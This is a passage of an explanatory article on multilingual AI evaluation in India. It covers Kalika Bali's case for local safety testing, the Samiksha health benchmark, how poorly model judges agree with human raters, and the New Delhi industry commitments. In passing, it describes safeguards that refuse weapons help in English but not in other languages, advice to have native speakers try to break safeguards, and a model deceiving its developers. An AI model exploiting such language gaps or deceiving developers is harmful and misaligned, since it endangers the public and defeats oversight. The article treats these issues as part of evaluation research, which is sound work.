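Shared phones make this worse. Raina Ghosh of the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian non-profit, cites a 2023 Nielsen survey in which 39% of women online in rural India used shared devices. She also describes male relatives policing how women use phones. A woman who asks a health chatbot about contraception on her husband's phone could be at risk even if every answer is correct.

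The Indian news site BOOM reported in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* that a new mother in Jharkhand lost her food supplements because identity-verification software could not match her face to a photograph taken eight years earlier. She could not receive the one-time password either, because her husband had the phone linked to her identity record with him in Delhi, where he worked on a building site. The system involved no chatbot and no English, and a benchmark for language models would not have detected the failure.

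AI Ireland reports that Bali prefers gender-aware to gender-neutral technology, and the example also helps explain why. A form that asks everyone for a phone number affects men and women differently, even though it treats them the same. She made a related point on a panel about women and work, which CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026), a bulletin from the summit, dates to 16 February. According to Dhanam, she said there that the way developers build AI makes it very easy to overlook women, whom she called "the largest minority community in the world".

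### Does this stretch the word "safety"?

A critic could accept all this evidence and still object to calling these problems AI safety. For many researchers, AI safety means preventing catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help or humans losing control of AI systems. If researchers in the field also take on wedding stories and phone numbers, they may have less time for catastrophes. The critic might add that caste bias matters but is already called unfairness.

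The recent history of AI summits lends some support to this objection. At Bletchley Park in England in 2023, more than two dozen countries warned of AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Before the Delhi summit, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted that Britain had presented its summit as being about safety, while India had chosen "impact". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, the summits' focus had shifted from existential risk to AI's real-world effects by the time of the Delhi meeting. One of the seven working groups in Delhi dealt with trusted AI, while others covered subjects such as inclusion, science and social good.

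Safety remained on the agenda. *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that Narendra Modi and Emmanuel Macron, the leaders of India and France, both called for it. But the critic worries that if the word covers everything from biological weapons to login screens, a leader can call for safety without promising anything in particular.

Bali did not start the practice of counting bias as a safety topic. Yong and colleagues treated toxicity and bias as a standard topic in safety research, and most of the papers they found on it were about English. If a test for racial bias in English counts as safety work, a test for caste bias should too, though a critic could consistently exclude both. Few safety papers dealt with other languages, so there is also little sign that this work has displaced other research.

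The two concerns overlap most where safeguards are uneven. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but not in some other language, the victims could be anywhere. Peppin and colleagues argue that gaps between languages expose speakers to accidental harm and allow deliberate misuse. So even someone who cares only about catastrophes has a reason to fund testing in Odia. Incitement to communal violence, which the Indian ministry includes in its tests, is another shared concern. It can kill many people without threatening humanity as a whole, and testers need local knowledge to recognise it.

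Otherwise the two concerns have little in common. Writing fairer stories about weddings would not make a model less likely to deceive its developers, and a model fully under human control could still favour Brahmins for scholarships. The work also needs different people, since an expert on dangerous pathogens is unlikely to notice a caste slur. Developers could reasonably call both kinds of work safety, provided they report the results separately so that no one treats a good score on caste bias as a test of dangerous capabilities, or vice versa.

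## How she would test models with the people who use them

In Delhi, Bali also called for universal protocols, robust evaluation methods and benchmarks that work across cultures, according to Outlook Business. This seems to conflict with her view that safety does not mean the same thing everywhere. If people in Lucknow and London have different ideas of harm, it is unclear what a universal test would measure. Her research suggests that testers everywhere could follow the same procedure, while local people decide what to ask and what counts as a good reply. The four-step design method that led her team to the Idu Mishmi dictionary also starts by asking people what they want.

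### What translated tests miss

Most tests in other languages began as English tests. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contained 242 datasets in 219 languages. They work at Bali's laboratory, and their title echoes the 2020 study she co-wrote, but she is not an author. They counted each dataset once for every language it covered. Of these dataset-language pairs, 56% used questions translated from English, 36% used questions people had written in the language itself, and the rest were partly adapted.

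Even a well-translated test can ask the wrong questions. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a health test translated from English may not cover what Indians need to know about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most of the West. Translation can also lose important meaning. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who said that in some local languages the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water". A model that takes this literally could miss an emergency, and a test translated from English might not reveal the problem because it might use a textbook phrase instead.

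The one big advantage of translated tests is that the questions are the same in every language. The evidence that models do worse in Igbo than in English comes from a largely translated exam. If each language had its own questions, a low score in Igbo might only mean that the Igbo questions were harder.

Many languages have hardly any tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that more than a third of the 219 languages appeared in only one benchmark, so nobody can check a result in those languages against a second benchmark. The best-resourced languages typically had tests for 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages with the least data had tests for one to three.

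Safety tests are especially rare. The audit's text reports roughly 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, but the percentages in its chart imply about 100, out of some 2,400 pairings of all kinds. By the chart's figures, only about eight of those 100 involve languages in the two classes with the least data. Either total supports Bali's claim that the tests do not exist for many languages.

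Companies make little use of the tests that exist. Of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, about a third came with no multilingual results, and only four came with results from safety tests in several languages. Two of the four were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Yong and colleagues had earlier found a similar proportion.

The audit's results on memorised answers are more encouraging. The team reworded each question nine times and checked whether models did better on the original wording, which would suggest they had seen it in training. On an older set of translated maths problems, 45.5% of the combinations of model and language showed signs of this. The figure was 1.7% for Global MMLU and zero for MILU, the two exams used for most of the 2026 scores given earlier. Chance alone could produce up to about 5%, so memorisation probably does not explain the high scores on those exams,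 although the check covered only seven models.

### Samiksha, step by step

The Samiksha project, whose name comes from a Sanskrit word for careful analysis, is the fullest example of the testing Bali wants. Microsoft Research India ran it in mid-2025 with Karya, which recruited the data workers, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American organisation that wants the public to have a say in how AI is tested. Bali co-wrote the first study of the project, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

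The researchers first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They asked what people want to know and what a good or misleading answer looks like. The organisations said that users often leave out important details, so a chatbot should ask for them before giving advice. They also wanted simple, reassuring language and answers that took the user's family into account. The researchers sorted the topics into eight themes, such as maternal health and the care of older relatives, and added a category for everything else.

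Fifteen data workers then wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. Another had heard that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if this was true. A third said that the older women at home wanted babies breastfed right after birth, but that hospital doctors prevented it. A medical exam would have one right answer to this last question, but the person asking also has to live with those older women.

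The workers also adapted 260 real users' questions from a chatbot's logs into each language. The team left these out of the ratings because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

Three models answered the 810 new questions: Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and India's Sarvam-M. A group of 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also picked the better answer from pairs. Two models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same tasks, so Sarvam-M was judging some of its own answers.

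Qwen3 had the highest average score, Sarvam-M was close behind and Llama came last. People and model judges broadly agreed on this order. In the paired comparisons, all the judges again put Llama last, but people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M was also a judge, and it preferred Qwen3 to itself. Sarvam-M, the Indian model, came close to Qwen3 at about a tenth of its size, which is encouraging for Bali, who hopes for smaller models that run on cheaper hardware.

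### Can a model mark the answers?

Model judges are fast and cheap, but in Samiksha their scores for individual answers had little to do with the scores people gave. The correlation was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two sets of scores have in common, which here is about 1.7%. A model judge's score is therefore almost no help in predicting how a person would rate the same answer. The two model judges correlated with each other at about 0.40, so they shared about 16% of the variation.

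This does not prove that the model judges were wrong. They gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate. People may also have disagreed with one another, but Hamna and colleagues do not report how often. Still, the judges were probably missing some real faults, because people marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and awkward language that the judges tended to overlook.

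How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of answers, so a judge can rank models roughly correctly even if its scores for single answers are unreliable. That may be enough for a hospital choosing between two chatbots. A safety test usually has to find the few answers that could hurt someone, and a judge that scores nearly every answer highly will miss many of them. GPT-4o also labelled the answers in *IndicSafe*, although spotting a harmful answer is a different task from rating a helpful one.

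Governments have encountered the same problem. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, describes joint testing led by Singapore. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Model judges differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is among the languages with the most data, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the differences. The Forum advises companies to check a model judge separately in each language before relying on it.

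Hamna and colleagues suggest having model judges do most of the sorting and people check the riskiest cases, because rating tens of thousands of answers by hand would cost too much. But human rating may be more affordable than that implies. Karya paid 20 rupees, less than a quarter of a dollar, for each rating task. At that rate, having one person rate a model's answers to all 23,785 questions in the later Samiksha benchmark would cost about $5,000 in workers' pay, plus training and supervision. The total is low partly because the workers are paid so little.

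Such testing need not be slow either. In 2024 the same laboratory ran *PARIKSHA*, without Bali as an author, and collected 90,000 evaluations by people and 50,000 by models, covering 29 models in ten Indian languages. Karya reports in *LLM Evaluation for Microsoft* that what appears to be the same project took three weeks. A large AI company could do this before every major release, though it would still need models to judge the many versions it tries during development.

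### Who counts as the community?

The fifteen people who wrote the first 810 questions were between 19 and 36 years old. Eleven were women, all but one had a university education, and all used chatbots regularly. Bali's access argument is about different people, who read with difficulty and may not have a phone of their own. Such people influenced the questions only through the organisations. Even the theme on old age is about looking after older relatives, so it mostly reflects carers' worries.

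Nobody checked whether the answers were medically correct. The raters judged only whether an answer seemed accurate, and told the researchers that they found this hard. A native speaker is the best judge of whether an answer is good Malayalam, but GPT-4o may well be more reliable on tuberculosis drugs than a 25-year-old rater with no medical training. So when the two disagree about accuracy, the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

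The researchers acknowledge other problems. Their sample questions influenced the workers, so an example about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. The new questions were also less urgent than many that people ask in real life. Each model gave only one reply, so the test could not measure whether a chatbot would ask about missing details before answering, as the organisations wanted. All three models are now old, so the ranking has little practical use.

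### The larger benchmark and GPT-5

Bali also co-authored *Samiksha*, the much larger study that followed, with Bhat, Hamna and colleagues. It has 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance in ten Indian languages and Indian English. Model judges scored 17 models, and people rated 14 of them. Because raters in the earlier study had struggled to judge accuracy, the team asked raters this time how far they would trust an answer. It also asked whether the answer showed an understanding of their local context.

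The model judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first, but people who scored one answer at a time ranked it last, which the researchers call the "GPT-5 paradox". When people chose between two answers, GPT-5 came second, just behind Google's Gemma 3, so the human ranking also depended on how the researchers asked. One possible reason is that the single scores came partly from a checklist of faults, including excessive length, and GPT-5 tended to be wordy and full of jargon. A rater might mark several faults in its answer and still prefer it to a less detailed one. The single scores were also close, with the best model at 2.68 and GPT-5 at about 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 3.

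Overall, the rankings by people and model judges had a Kendall correlation of 0.27. Ignoring ties, people and model judges put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The 0.27 cannot be compared directly with the earlier 0.13, which was for single answers.

Model judges can improve when given examples of human ratings. When Bhat and colleagues gave some to Sarvam-M, its ranking of models came much closer to people's, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. But somebody first has to collect those ratings in the right language and on the right subject.

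The study also found mistakes that a translated exam would be unlikely to catch. One person asked in Bengali whether it was safe to pay an electricity bill online, and the model recommended payment services used in Bangladesh rather than India. The guess was understandable, since more Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh than in India and nobody had told the model where the user was. The researchers think the model should ask for the user's location in such cases.

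### One procedure, different ideas of harm

Samiksha partly reconciles Bali's two demands. The steps could be the same in Kenya or Peru, with different organisations, questions and raters. Some of what local people say is also useful everywhere. Health experts told Bhat and colleagues that when symptoms are urgent, a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened people may choose the remedy and delay treatment. That seems just as true in Ohio, which supports Bali's view that this is everybody's problem.

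Other advice is harder to turn into a rule. In the first study, one organisation liked a reassuring answer even if it was slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations also asked for answers that consider the family as well as the individual. But an answer that brings in the family could harm the woman in one of the researchers' sample questions, who could not speak freely to her gynaecologist "because she tells my mother everything".

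A test that averages local opinion can therefore hide the views of a minority within the community. Raters from dominant castes might see nothing wrong with an answer that a Dalit would find insulting. The published details of the first fifteen workers do not include caste. Recruiting more varied raters and reporting their disagreements would help. But some protections, such as a patient's privacy, should probably not depend on what most raters think, so Bali's universal protocols would need some fixed content as well as a fixed procedure.

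The Frontier Model Forum proposes something similar for tests on weapons and cyberattacks. It suggests thorough testing in some languages, basic testing in others and a minimum level of safety for languages with little data. Local conditions matter even in these tests, because the same answer about biological materials may be more dangerous in a country that controls them loosely.

Local questions also make languages harder to compare. In the larger Samiksha study, people rated answers in Hindi slightly higher on average than answers in Indian English. The Hindi answers may have been better, but the Hindi raters may also have been more generous or the questions easier. So Samiksha alone cannot establish that a model serves one language worse than another, a claim that is central to Bali's case. She needs translated tests to measure the gap and local ones to find what the translations leave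 out. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between wide coverage and local relevance, and argue that the field will have to accept some variation.

Most efforts treat the language gap as a problem of coverage rather than control, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*. Samiksha gives users more influence than a translated test does, because they write the questions and rate the answers, but they still cannot make a company fix a model or delay its release.

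### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, AI companies at the Delhi summit promised to do more of this testing. The signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Bali's employer, Microsoft, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The Indian signatories include Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

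One of the two commitments is to share anonymised data on how people use AI. The other is to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures, as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports. The second is close to what Bali asked for, but a company could meet it by helping with one dataset in one language, and would not have to test for safety in particular. Both commitments are also voluntary, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes. Bhatia and colleagues worry that the commitments could become a box-checking exercise, and want companies to publish their results and let independent researchers test their models.

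The next day, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. One of its first projects is to build multilingual benchmarks with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, Microsoft's partners on Samiksha. At the launch, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, asked how such community-led work could extend to thousands of languages and still be sustainable, Digital Watch reports. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said of companies' incentives that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

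The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief cites the commitments and gives companies fairly detailed advice, such as having native speakers try to break the safeguards and reporting results separately for each language. It contains no new test results from the companies, so it does not show whether any of them has started to follow the advice.
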